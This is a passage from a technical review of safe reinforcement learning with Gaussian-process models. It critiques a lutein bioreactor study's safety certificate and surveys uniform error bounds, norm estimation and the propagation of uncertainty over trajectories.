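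The policy sets the nitrate inflow (0.1 to 100 mg per hour) and the light intensity (100 to 1,000 µmol per square metre per second) once a day, six times per batch. The objective is four times the final lutein concentration, minus small penalties for leftover nitrate and for changing the two controls.

The three constraints are that biomass may not exceed 2.6 g/L, lutein may not exceed 1.67 mg per gram of biomass, and nitrate must stay above a minimum. The intended minimum is presumably 150 mg/L, but the printed inequality uses −150 mg/L, which every concentration satisfies. Together, the first two constraints cap lutein at about 4.3 mg/L, so a policy that increases lutein production soon reaches these limits.

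Six parameters of the equations vary at random, each with a standard deviation of 2.5% of its mean, so about 95% of draws fall within 5% of the mean. This is the paper's "5% parametric uncertainty", which Mowbray and colleagues call a common lower bound for such processes. The initial biomass and nitrate also vary, by a little over 1%.

They simulated 32 batches for training data, with control sequences spread evenly over the allowed range. Each batch had six transitions, so each of the three GPs learned from 192 examples. To check the fit, they left out one batch at a time and predicted all of it from its initial state and controls. The average error was 2.5% for biomass, 4.3% for nitrate and 2.2% for lutein.

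These figures cover only the GPs' mean predictions, but the safety margin depends on the variance. Checking the variance would require counting how often the omitted batches fell inside the predicted range, and Mowbray and colleagues don't report that count.

### Results

The final policy satisfied every constraint in all 500 runs on the GPs and all 500 runs on the equations. The table compares the policy with two standard controllers.

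| Controller | Tested on | Runs that satisfied all constraints | Reported lower bound | Objective (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| policy trained on GPs | GPs | 100% | 1.0 | 15.29 ± 0.11 |
| policy trained on GPs | equations | 100% | 1.0 | 15.23 ± 0.096 |
| dynamic optimization, four initial states | equations | 4.8% to 6.8% | 0.030 to 0.046 | 16.61 to 16.68 ± 0.25 |
| nonlinear model predictive control | equations | 14.8% | 0.12 | 11.58 ± 4.07 |

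The objective fell by only 0.06 when the policy was run on the equations instead of the GPs. Mowbray and colleagues suggest that the drop could be due to chance, given the finite number of runs, or to a small mismatch between the two. Chance is unlikely, because with 500 runs on each side the difference is about nine standard errors. But the mismatch is tiny. They calculate that if it lies entirely in lutein, the GPs' average prediction was off by 0.375%. The margin therefore had very little plant-model mismatch to compensate for in this test.

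Dynamic optimization calculates one sequence of controls in advance and applies it without measuring the state again. Nonlinear model predictive control measures the state each day and replans the rest of the batch. Both used the true equations with every parameter at its mean, so their model was at least as good as the GPs, but neither method allowed for randomness.

That omission explains most of the failures. The best plan for a process without randomness runs along the limits, so a small disturbance pushes the state over them about half the time. If a plan touches a limit four times, with an independent 50% chance of crossing it each time, only about 6% of runs stay safe, which is close to what dynamic optimization achieved.

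When a disturbance pushed the state past a limit, the predictive controller also often had no plan that satisfied the constraints. It then switched to a substitute problem that penalised violations instead of forbidding them, which accounts for its low and erratic objective. Mowbray and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark represents the state of the art, which includes stochastic predictive controllers with their own margins.

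In exchange for safety, the policy reached an objective 8% to 9% below that of dynamic optimization. Its controls were almost identical in all the runs on the equations, which Mowbray and colleagues take as a sign that the policy handles randomness well through feedback. However, a controller that applies nearly the same inputs whatever it measures can't be using feedback much. The policy's safety probably comes mostly from following a path that stays clear of the limits, and dynamic optimization could have followed such a path too if its limits had been tightened.

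### Bands at each step and whole trajectories

For each constraint, Mowbray and colleagues also plotted the band between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the runs at every step. For biomass and nitrate, the bands from the equations and the GPs almost coincided. For the lutein ratio, the averages differed slightly, and the equations' band lay inside the GPs' band. They describe this as 99% of the real trajectories lying within the region that the GPs predicted. They conclude cautiously that the posterior variance "could be able to provide constraint satisfaction and ensure safe RL policies".

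The plot supports a figure below 99% for whole trajectories. A band from the 1st to the 99th percentile holds 98% of the runs at each step, but different runs can fall outside it at different steps, so up to 12% could leave it at least once over six steps. Because this band lies inside the GPs' band, the plot guarantees only that at least 88% of whole trajectories stay inside the GPs' band for this one constraint. The true share may well be higher, but finding it would require counting the runs that stay inside from start to finish.

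Bands also leave out the correlation between steps, which can greatly affect safety. For example, two reactors might each have a temperature of either 90°C or 110°C every day, with equal probability. The first keeps the same temperature for a whole six-day batch, while the second draws a new one each day. Their daily bands are identical, but with a limit of 100°C, half of the first reactor's batches are safe and only 1 in 64 of the second's are.

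The policy was supposed to fail in at most one run in a thousand, and runs that rare lie beyond the 99th percentile. With 500 runs, the edge of the band depends on the five most extreme, so the share of future runs beyond it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2%. The worst GP runs came very close to the limits, so there was little room for error.

Finally, the plot shows the bands only for the states that this policy visited. The variance penalty had kept the policy near the training data, where the GPs were accurate. The plot therefore doesn't show whether the variance is large enough where the GPs are inaccurate.

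### How much 500 clean runs can support

The direct count of safe runs is better evidence than the bands because it measures how often the joint constraint itself held. It is also a fair test, because the search for the backoff multipliers used only GP rollouts, so the 500 runs on the equations did not influence the choice of policy.

Suppose each run is safe with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then 500 safe runs in a row have probability $p^{500}$. The Clopper-Pearson lower bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%, if we want 95% confidence:

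$$p^{500} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/500} \approx 0.994 .$$

500 clean runs support the claim that at least 99.4% of runs are safe, which is below the target of 99.9%. A policy that fails once in 200 runs, five times as often as the target allows, would still pass a 500-run test 8% of the time. One that fails twice as often as allowed would pass 37% of the time.

The number of clean runs $n$ needed for the target follows from the same formula:

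$$0.999^{\,n} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2994.2 .$$

That is 2,995 runs without a violation at 95% confidence, or 4,603 at 99%. One violation would raise the 95% figure to about 4,740.

Mowbray and colleagues report a lower bound of 1.0 and don't state the confidence level. No finite number of runs can support a lower bound of exactly 1. Rounding 0.994 to one decimal place gives 1.0, but it removes the digits needed for a comparison with 0.999.

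The shortfall would be easy to fix in simulation, where a few thousand more six-step runs take very little compute. In a single physical reactor, at six days per batch, 2,995 batches would take 49 years, and all of them would have to finish without a violation.

Even with enough runs, the bound would apply only to runs whose parameters and initial states are drawn from the same distributions as the sample's. It would not cover a reactor that behaves differently from the equations.

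### Comparisons the study did not make

Mowbray and colleagues set out to test, among other things, whether including the posterior variance lowers the risk of moving the policy to the real process, but they did not train the second policy without the variance that this test requires. A full answer needs at least two comparison policies, one trained without the penalty on uncertain states and one with a constant backoff of about the same average size. If the constant backoff did equally well, the safety would come from having a margin, and the GP's variance would have contributed only the margin's average size. They also don't report the multipliers that the search selected, so the size of the final margin in standard deviations is unknown.

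They themselves raise a related question, whether their policy beat predictive control because reinforcement learning handles randomness better or because the GPs describe it. They believe both played a part and leave it to further experiments. They also expect their method to be competitive with stochastic predictive control, but did not run that comparison either.

The training data and the test came from the same equations with the same average parameters, which is the test's most important limitation as evidence for a certificate. The mismatch between a real plant and its model is often a persistent shift. Suppose a new strain of algae grows 10% faster than the old one. The assumed standard deviation of the growth rate is 2.5%, so the new strain lies four standard deviations from the mean, and hardly any batch in the training data or the test would resemble it. The random parameters also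 have a time index in the problem statement, which suggests they are redrawn at every step. Errors from redrawn parameters partly cancel over six days, whereas a faster strain pushes the biomass towards its limit every day.

Every batch also started from a state drawn from the same distribution used in training. Mowbray and colleagues warn that the policy will probably perform worse from other starting points. A plant operator would want to know how much worse, because contaminated or badly measured first charges are common.

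### Later work in process control

Later studies have mostly changed what the GP predicts. In *Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Q-learning for Sample-Efficient Experimentation*, Bloor, Mowbray and colleagues (2026) fit GPs to the expected future reward of each action instead of to the dynamics, because a dynamics model's errors compound over a rollout. They aim to learn from fewer experiments, and their simulated benchmarks include a photosynthetic process that produces biomass. They note that the benchmarks penalise constraint violations without preventing them. In *GP–RL–MPC* (2026), Li and Lee likewise use their GP to predict future cost, and test the controller on another simulated chemical reactor. Neither study repeats the lutein test's comparison between predicted and real trajectories.

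Tan, Mitsos and Cramer (2026) come closer to making the missing comparison in *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*. They simulated a polymerisation reactor whose temperature must stay within 2°C of 90°C. Their controller began with data from a single batch and refitted its GPs after each new batch. They ran it with and without a margin based on the GPs' variance, set so that each constraint would hold with 95% probability at each step.

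When the goal was to make as much polymer as possible, the first batch severely violated the limits without the margin but stayed within them in all 20 simulations with it. The controller with the margin made much less product at first but caught up after about seven batches, as new data reduced the variance. When the task was only to hold the temperature at 90°C, the margin made no visible difference. That target lies midway between the limits, and the objective already included the variance, so the controller was cautious even without the margin.

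This is better evidence that a variance-based margin can prevent violations, but it has limits. Twenty runs without a violation show, at 95% confidence, only that at least 86% of runs would be safe. Measurement noise was the only source of randomness, and Tan and colleagues note that their controller needs measurements of every state, which real plants usually can't supply in real time. They compared the margin only with no margin and didn't test a constant one.

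In *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing the variance from a controller trained on 95 recorded start-ups of a simulated polymerisation reactor. Their GP predicts the return, which is the total discounted reward that follows an action. The controller picks the action with the highest predicted return minus $\kappa$ standard deviations. When $\kappa = 0$, which removes the variance, 13 of 15 start-ups failed, compared with none when $\kappa = 3$. The 15 runs combined five fitted GPs with three sequences of measurement noise, but all used the same plant parameters.

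On five recorded start-ups kept out of training, the GP's 95% intervals contained 94% of the returns. Yet the same GP led to 13 failures when the controller ignored its variance. Recorded start-ups contain actions that earlier controllers chose, while an optimiser exploits the GP's errors elsewhere. For the same reason, Chan and colleagues say that the 99.87% probability attached to three standard deviations applies to one fixed action. It is not guaranteed to hold for the best of several hundred candidates, or along a whole trajectory.

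A second GP used a squared-exponential kernel and a different summary of the training data. Its coverage on the held-out start-ups was again 94%, but its controller needed $\kappa$ of at least 3 to stay near the data once the reactor had settled, and it then held the temperature 2°C away from its target. Good coverage on recorded data did not show how differently the two GPs would behave in control.

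## When does a multiple of the standard deviation provably bound the model's error?

A margin of $\beta$ posterior standard deviations, where $\beta$ is the scaling factor described earlier, is sound if it is at least as large as the model's true error at every input the policy may reach. Proving this requires a $\beta$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error $|f(z)-\mu(z)|$ is at most $\beta\,\sigma(z)$ at all inputs $z$ simultaneously. Such a guarantee is called a uniform error bound.

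Two standard deviations are too few to bound the model's error at every input a policy visits, even if the GP's assumptions are right. If a policy visits 100 inputs that lie many length scales from each other and from the data, the probability that all 100 of the usual 95% intervals contain the true value is only 0.6%. To cover all 100 with 95% probability, each interval must extend about 3.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean.

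A continuous range contains infinitely many inputs, so counting them this way would make the multiplier infinite. Every proof therefore assumes something about how much $f$ can change from one input to the next. Bayesian proofs assume that the plant is a random draw from the GP prior, while frequentist proofs assume that it is a fixed function of limited complexity. In both cases, a system with several state components needs a bound for each, which increases $\beta$ only slightly because $\beta$ depends on $\delta$ only through a logarithm.

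### If the plant is a draw from the prior

Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, assume that $f$ is a sample from the GP and that the noise is Gaussian. Their proof starts with a grid of $M$ inputs, fine enough that every possible input lies within a distance $\tau$ of a grid point. At one grid point, the error exceeds $\beta$ standard deviations with probability at most $e^{-\beta^2/2}$. By Boole's inequality, the probability of a failure anywhere on the grid is at most $M e^{-\beta^2/2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

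$$\beta = \sqrt{2\ln\frac{M}{\delta}} .$$

(Their paper uses the symbol $\beta$ for the square of this number.) Extra terms then cover the gaps between grid points:

$$|f(z)-\mu(z)| \le \beta\,\sigma(z) + (L_f + L_\mu)\,\tau + \beta\,\omega(\tau).$$

The Lipschitz constants $L_f$ and $L_\mu$ are upper limits on the slopes of $f$ and the posterior mean, and $\omega(\tau)$ limits how much the standard deviation can change over a distance $\tau$. Everything except $L_f$ follows from the kernel and the data. Lederer and colleagues suggest taking $L_f$ from a simplified physical model. If no such model is available, they derive a value from the prior, which makes very steep functions improbable.

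A problem the size of the lutein reactor, with five input dimensions (three concentrations and two controls) and 192 training examples, shows how large these terms get. Suppose each dimension runs from 0 to 1, the kernel is squared-exponential with signal variance and length scale 1, and the noise variance and $\delta$ are both 0.01. With $\tau = 0.01$, $\beta$ is 7.5, but the guaranteed limit on $\omega$ is 15 times the prior standard deviation, so the bound is useless. With $\tau = 10^{-11}$, the extra terms fall below 0.01 and $\beta$ rises only to 16. A grid this fine never has to be built, because the proof uses only the number of points in it.

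If the plant really is a draw from this prior, a multiple much smaller than 16 is probably enough, since the limit on $\omega$ is crude. But the theorem doesn't justify a smaller multiple, and 16 needs dense data to give a useful bound. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2021) derives an upper limit on the posterior variance from the number of training points within a given distance. In the example, ten points within a tenth of a length scale guarantee a standard deviation of at most 0.10. Multiplied by 16, this gives an error bound of 1.7, which is larger than the prior standard deviation. Adding more points at that distance hardly improves the guarantee, so they would have to lie closer.

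The 2021 paper also uses known limits on the derivatives of $f$ to choose the prior. When fitting the hyperparameters, it considers only values for which the GP's sample functions agree with these limits. This makes the Bayesian assumption more credible, but the plant still has to be a typical draw from the resulting prior.

### If the plant is a fixed function

The frequentist theorems assume that $f$ belongs to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) and that its norm there is at most a known number $B$. The space contains weighted sums of copies of the kernel, $f(z) = \sum_i a_i k(z, z_i)$, and the limits of such sums. The norm measures how complex a function is by the kernel's standard:

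$$\lVert f\rVert_k^2 = \sum_i\sum_j a_i a_j\, k(z_i,z_j).$$

With a signal variance of 1, a single bump of height 10 has a norm of 10. Rapid change also raises the norm, because

$$|f(z)-f(z')| \le \lVert f\rVert_k\,\sqrt{2-2k(z,z')} .$$

Under a squared-exponential kernel, a function that changes by 1 over a tenth of a length scale has a norm of at least 10. The norm also differs between the two plants in the earlier one-observation example. A function equal to 1 at inputs 0 and 0.5 can have a norm as low as 1.03. The plant that the 95% interval almost always missed equals 1 at input 0 and 2.2 at input 0.5, so its norm is at least 2.97.

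Lederer and colleagues object that the space is too small. For a squared-exponential kernel, it contains only analytic functions, which are extremely smooth, whereas the GP can approximate any continuous function. This advantage is limited because draws from this GP are also infinitely differentiable, so a plant with a kink, such as where a valve reaches its stop, satisfies neither assumption. Scampicchio and colleagues still recommend non-Bayesian bounds where a robust safety guarantee is required.

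Srinivas and colleagues published the first bound of this kind in 2010, for noise of limited size and with large numerical constants. Chowdhury and Gopalan improved it in 2017 to

$$\beta = B + R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\right)} ,$$

where $R$ describes the noise and $\gamma_{t-1}$, the maximum information gain, is the most that any $t-1$ measurements could reveal about the function. This quantity is hard to calculate, and it reflects the most informative possible data instead of the data at hand. In 2021 Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe replaced it with a determinant that a program can compute from the actual inputs. According to Fiedler and colleagues, a slightly better formula had followed all along from a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori, published in 2012, which machine learning researchers seldom used:

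$$\beta = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\left(I + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}K\right) + 2\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}} .$$

(They also print a version that counts the determinant's logarithm twice, but their next derivation uses the form above. The slip only makes $\beta$ larger.)

$B$ accounts for the uncertainty that remains even when the data have no noise. Many functions pass through the same data points, and a larger norm lets them differ more between those points.

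The rest of the formula accounts for the noise. Large noise values must be no more likely than under a Gaussian with standard deviation $R$, and $\lambda$ is the noise variance entered into the GP. If $\lambda$ equals $R^2$, the fraction in front of the root is 1.

The determinant grows with the amount and variety of the data. With $\lambda = 0.01$, its logarithm is 9.2 for 100 measurements at one input and 462 for 100 measurements many length scales apart. For $\delta = 0.05$, the noise part of $\beta$ is then 3.9 in the first case and 21.6 in the second. More data can therefore raise the multiplier, although they also shrink the standard deviation it multiplies.

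The proof shows that the error at $z$ is at most $\sigma(z)$ times a number that depends on the whole function or the whole noise record and is the same for every input. If that number is small enough, the bound holds at all inputs at once, so the proof doesn't need a grid.

In the one-observation example, $\beta$ is 6.3 when $B = 3$, $R = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The interval at input 0.5 is then 0.87 ± 3.0, which contains the value 2.2 that lies outside the two-standard-deviation interval.

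### Tighter versions from 2026

That formula gives a loose bound far from the data. At input 2, the same $\beta$ gives an error bound of 6.2. But a norm of at most 3 guarantees that $f$ lies between −3 and 3 everywhere, so with a posterior mean of 0.13 the error can't exceed 3.13. The bound is loose because it multiplies the noise term by $\sigma(z)$, which is largest far from the data, where measurement noise hardly affects the prediction.

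Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, bound the two sources of error separately. For noise with Gaussian-like tails, their bound has the form

$$|f(z)-\mu(z)| \le B\,\tilde\sigma(z) + c\,R\,\lVert h(z)\rVert + \Delta .$$

The vector $h(z)$ contains the weights that the posterior mean gives each observed output, so the noise term vanishes far from the data. $\tilde\sigma(z)$ is the posterior standard deviation without the part due to noise. The factor $c$ and the small term $\Delta$ come from a grid argument like the Bayesian one. On a range of width 4, the bound for the one-observation example falls from 3.0 to 1.9 at input 0.5 and from 6.2 to 3.1 at input 2.

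In simulations with up to 1,000 data points and one to three input dimensions, the new bound by Teutsch and colleagues was always tighter than Abbasi-Yadkori's, and its advantage grew with the dimension. A 2021 bound by Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe was up to 7.5% tighter with few data points, but it widened as data accumulated. The Teutsch bound also covers heavier-tailed noise and noise correlated between measurements, which the older bounds exclude.

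However, the newer bound is derived for training inputs that are fixed in advance. In a recorded trajectory, each state is both the noisy output of one step and part of the input to the next, so the inputs depend on earlier noise. Abbasi-Yadkori's bound allows this dependence, but the newer one would have to be extended before it applied to dynamics data with process noise.

Another 2026 paper, *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, extends the older bound to an approximation of the GP that takes less computation. Its formula has two more terms for the approximation error. Both papers still require a known limit $B$.

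### The customary factor of 2

Engineers rarely calculate $\beta$. Fiedler and colleagues list published implementations that set it to 2, 3 or 4, and Scampicchio and colleagues report the same practice in predictive control. The theorems don't apply to such constants, though the margin might still be wide enough to contain the model's error.

Fiedler and colleagues tested a multiple of two on 100 random functions, each with an RKHS norm of exactly 10. For each function they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a GP with the correct kernel to each data set, and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the mean everywhere. On average, the function went outside this range for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions.

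The standard deviation of these counts is close to its maximum, since counts between 0 and 10,000 with this average cannot have one much above 4,450. The bound must therefore have failed on most data sets for some functions and on very few for others. This is probably because the test, as described, took measurements between 0 and 1 but checked the bound from −2 to 2. Far from the data, the model's mean is near 0 and its posterior standard deviation is near 1, so the bound fails wherever the function exceeds 2 in absolute value, whatever the noise.

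A broken bound doesn't always cause an accident, so they also tested SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015 for tuning a system by experiment. The input might be a controller setting, and the output a performance score that must stay above a threshold. SafeOpt starts from a setting known to be safe. It then uses the lower bound $\mu - \beta\sigma$ and a limit on the function's slope to classify settings as safe, and tests only those. Each result updates the GP and may add to the settings classified as safe.

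The table gives results for 100 functions of norm 10, each tested in 10,000 runs of 20 experiments. Performance is the share of the gap between the threshold and the true maximum that the best setting closed. The last row shows a different algorithm, LoSBO, which relies on the slope limit for safety.

| Choice of $\beta$ | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
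|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| formula, norm limit 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| formula, norm limit 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| formula, norm limit 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO, constant 2 | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

With a factor of 2, SafeOpt violated the threshold in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on the worst function, which Fiedler and colleagues call "certainly unacceptable" for most uses of the algorithm. The average violation rate over all functions was 3.95%, below the 5% one might expect from two standard deviations. But an engineer has one plant and cannot tell from the GP whether it resembles the average function or the worst one.

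With the correct norm, there were no violations, although the chosen $\delta$ would have allowed them in 1% of runs. But the algorithm also became so conservative that 30% of runs never got beyond the starting point. The functions had norm 10, so the first term of $\beta$ was 10, five times the usual value, before accounting for noise.

By the same comparison, the original backoff of 55 standard deviations in the learned policy for the lutein reactor would have covered one-step model errors for a norm of several tens. Without the final multipliers, we can't tell what norm the tuned margin would cover.

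### Where would a norm limit come from?

The main objection to the frequentist theorems is that nobody knows how to obtain the norm bound $B$ from engineering knowledge. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) consider it mostly harmless to assume that the function belongs to the space, but call the need to know a bound on its norm "a severe limitation".

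Fiedler and colleagues reviewed many ways to express the norm and found none that turns what an engineer might know, such as a maximum reaction rate, into a number for $B$. For common kernels, the norm is an integral over the function's frequencies that gives more weight to high ones. Other formulas give lower bounds that approach the norm as they use the function's exact values at more points. The norm also depends on the kernel, so the same plant has a different norm for every length scale.

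Choosing a very large $B$ to be safe doesn't solve the problem, because too large a value can prevent runs from starting. In the table, doubling the correct value did this to more than two thirds of runs. An engineer with no sense of the scale of $B$ also can't tell whether 10 or 1,000 is large.

Even specialists can set $B$ too low. Teutsch and colleagues used $B = 1$ in a simulated control task where the unknown part of the dynamics was $e^{-x^2}\sin(10x)$. Their kernel's length scale is so short that the function's values at neighbouring peaks are practically unrelated, so the squared norm is at least the sum of the squared peak heights. The two tallest peaks, at $x = \pm 0.157$, have heights of about ±0.98, which gives a norm of at least 1.38. Including the smaller peaks raises this to 2. The published settings therefore violate the theorem's assumption that the norm is at most $B$. The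 test would not have exposed the mistake, because it compared only how often the controller found an input it could consider safe and the resulting control cost.

### Estimating the norm from data

Data alone can't supply an upper limit $B$ on the norm of $f$. For any finite set of measurements, the space contains functions with arbitrarily large norm that are zero at every measured input. Adding one of these to $f$ leaves the noise-free measurements unchanged, so estimating $B$ requires a further assumption that rules such functions out.

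In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) generate thousands of random functions that fit the measurements and calculate their norms. They assume that the average norm over infinitely many such functions would be at least the norm of the true function, and they use a standard inequality to account for the finite sample. In examples where the true norm was 1, the resulting upper bound on the norm was 5.71 with five measurements, 2.96 with twenty and 1.71 with fifty.

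The user has to choose how large the random functions' coefficients may be. If this range is too narrow, the random functions vary too little and the assumption fails. Tokmak and colleagues say this failure is most likely when the true norm is very large and there are few measurements. In one test, they deliberately made the range too narrow. The algorithm still avoided violations, probably because it also used a neural network's estimate of the norm, which carries no guarantee.

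The next version, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), instead assumes that the norm of the true function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Under this assumption, the true norm is unlikely to exceed nearly all of the others. From 1,000 random functions, the method can discard the largest norms, just under 80 of them, and use the next largest as $B$. With 99% confidence, the probability that this $B$ bounds the true norm is at least 90%.

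In a test on 200 functions, the limit was too low for two. The test functions were random sums of kernels, much like the functions used for the estimate, so the test favoured the assumption. The full guarantee combines the 90% with the error bound's 99%, giving a safety probability of about 89%, far below the 99.9% that Mowbray and colleagues wanted for their reactor.

In their 2025 paper, Tokmak and colleagues also tested a problem close to moving a policy from a model to the real system. They trained policies for six simulated machines, then altered the simulations, for instance by adding wind to a lunar lander. Their algorithm adjusted each policy by adding a constant to its actions, and it improved the reward without violating the safety limit. SafeOpt with a low guess for the norm often violated the limit. On a real pendulum, the new algorithm improved a balancing controller in 30 experiments,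 all of them safe. These experiments adjusted a few parameters from a safe starting point, which is much easier than certifying a complete dynamics model.

Tokmak and colleagues concede that the assumption puts a prior on $f$ and that they are "essentially" in the Bayesian setting. An operator who accepts their bound on the norm therefore trusts that the plant resembles randomly generated functions.

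### Safety from a slope limit

Fiedler and colleagues propose to drop the norm instead. Their algorithm LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, requires a limit $L$ on the function's slope and a limit $E$ on the size of the noise. After measuring $y$ at input $x$, it treats another input $x'$ as safe if

$$y - E - L\,\lVert x'-x\rVert \ge h .$$

For example, suppose the score must stay above 8, a measurement gives 10, the noise is at most 0.5, and the score changes by at most 2 per unit of input. If the limits on the noise and the rate of change are correct, all inputs within 0.75 of the measured one are certain to be safe.

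LoSBO uses the GP only to choose which safe input to test next, so the kernel, hyperparameters and $\beta$ can all be wrong without endangering the plant. In the experiments above, LoSBO had no violations and performed better than SafeOpt with the correct norm, although it used $\beta = 2$.

Its slope limit was 10% above the true function's largest slope, which no engineer would know. Tokmak and colleagues object that Lipschitz constants are usually unknown too and about as hard to estimate as RKHS norms. Fiedler and colleagues answer that a slope limit has a clear physical meaning and can come from physics or a detailed simulation. That is an advantage, since an engineer can dispute a maximum rate of change more easily than a norm. But a limit from a simulation is only as accurate as the simulation, and plant-model mismatch may affect slopes too.

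LoSBO also does not rely on the posterior variance for safety. Its margin depends on the distance to individual measurements, which works for a few controller settings but not for the reactor's five-dimensional dynamics. If 192 points filled the unit cube evenly, neighbours would be about 0.35 apart, and halving that distance would take 32 times as many points.

### Unknown hyperparameters

All the bounds built on the posterior variance assume that the kernel is right, including its length scales. In another test by Fiedler and colleagues, SafeOpt used a length scale four times too long, and violations returned even though the norm limit was the functions' true norm. (The reported rates contradict each other: 12.57% of all runs, but only 943 of 10,000 for the worst function.)

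*Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, by Capone, Lederer and Hirche, replaces known length scales with a prior distribution over them. Bayes' rule gives a range that contains the true length scales with high probability. The method computes the standard deviation from the shortest length scales in that range, which makes it grow fastest away from the data, and multiplies it by

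$$g\left(\beta_{\max} + \frac{2\lVert y\rVert}{\sigma_n}\right), \qquad g = \sqrt{\prod_i \frac{\ell_i^{\text{long}}}{\ell_i^{\text{short}}}} .$$

Here $\beta_{\max}$ is the largest multiplier required for any length scale in the range, and $g$ corrects for the width of the range. The term with $\lVert y\rVert$, the overall size of the observed outputs, accounts for error in the posterior mean from using the wrong length scales.

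The resulting multiplier is very large. With 192 outputs of typical size 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the last term alone is 277. If each of five length scales is uncertain by a factor of 2, $g$ is 5.7 and the multiplier exceeds 1,500. Capone and colleagues say the theoretical values are too conservative to use. In their experiments, they kept the standard deviation from the shortest length scales but set the multiplier by hand to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4.

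They then counted how many test points fell outside the resulting band. On data from a robot arm with 21 input variables and 850 training points, 98% of the test points fell outside the band of an ordinary GP with fitted hyperparameters, and 8% fell outside the new method's band. On Boston house prices with 450 training points, the rates were 48% and 35%. With a correct Gaussian, about 16% would fall outside at this multiplier. Noise accounts for some of the misses, because the test outputs are noisy and the band is for the noise-free function, but the noise was the same for both methods.

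They also simulated a one-link robot arm whose controller had learned the dynamics from only ten data points. The arm stayed within the desired distance of its target with the new standard deviation, but not with an ordinary GP. The shorter length scales made the margin more realistic. But the multiplier was chosen by hand, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any of these results.

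## What happens to the bound over a whole trajectory?

A uniform error bound limits the model's error over one step from a known state. The model then makes its next prediction from the state it predicted, which differs slightly from the plant's actual state. The error after two steps therefore includes the model's error on the second step and the first step's error propagated through the plant's dynamics.

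Let $F(x)$ be the plant's next state when the policy acts in state $x$, and $M(x)$ the model's prediction of it. Suppose that the model is wrong by at most $b$ in any one step, and that $F$ stretches the distance between two states by at most a factor $L$, its Lipschitz constant. If the plant is at $x_t$ and the model predicted $\hat x_t$, the error is $e_t = \lVert x_t - \hat x_t\rVert$. Adding and subtracting $F(\hat x_t)$ gives

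$$e_{t+1} \le \lVert F(x_t)-F(\hat x_t)\rVert + \lVert F(\hat x_t)-M(\hat x_t)\rVert \le L\,e_t + b .$$

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, use the same recursion in their proofs. If the model starts from the plant's true state, $n$ steps give

$$e_n \le b\left(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1}\right).$$

After six steps the bound is about $4.7b$ for $L = 0.9$, $9.9b$ for $L = 1.2$ and $20.8b$ for $L = 1.5$. With a one-step error of at most 0.5°C, the reactor's temperature could be up to 2.3°C, 5.0°C or 10.4°C from the prediction. When $L$ is 0.9, the bound never exceeds $10b$, however long the rollout is. When $L$ is 1.2, it reaches almost $1{,}200b$ after 30 steps.

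A uniform bound covers all inputs at once. For a plant without process noise, the trajectory bound therefore holds with the same probability as the uniform bound, regardless of the trajectory's length and without dividing the risk among time steps.

The difficulty is finding a tight value for $L$. Suppose the plant multiplies deviations by 1.2 at each step, and the policy corrects each deviation by half its size. The true factor is then $1.2 - 0.5 = 0.7$, and the six-step bound is $2.9b$. But a program that is given only how strongly the plant and the policy can each react has to add the two effects, because they might reinforce each other. It gets a factor of $1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7$ and a bound of $33b$.

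### Approximate ways to carry uncertainty forward

Most practical methods estimate a distribution of future states instead of bounding the worst case. Moment matching represents each predicted state by a Gaussian. The exact distribution of the next state is the GP's prediction averaged over all the states in that Gaussian. This average usually has no simple formula, so the method replaces it with another Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, at least approximately. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) uses a version that approximates the mean and variance by a Taylor expansion, which needs only one short calculation per step.

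The Gaussian can be badly wrong about rare events even if its mean and variance are exact. Suppose a pendulum stays upright in 99% of cases and falls to 90° in the other 1%. The angle has a mean of 0.9° and a standard deviation of about 9°. A Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation assigns a probability of less than one in a million to angles above 45°, but the true probability is 1%.

Moment matching in this form also uses the GP's variance at each step as though the function's value there were independent of its values at earlier steps. Simulated rollouts have the same defect if they draw each transition independently from the GP's posterior. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this scheme TS1 and notes that it injects independent noise at each step.

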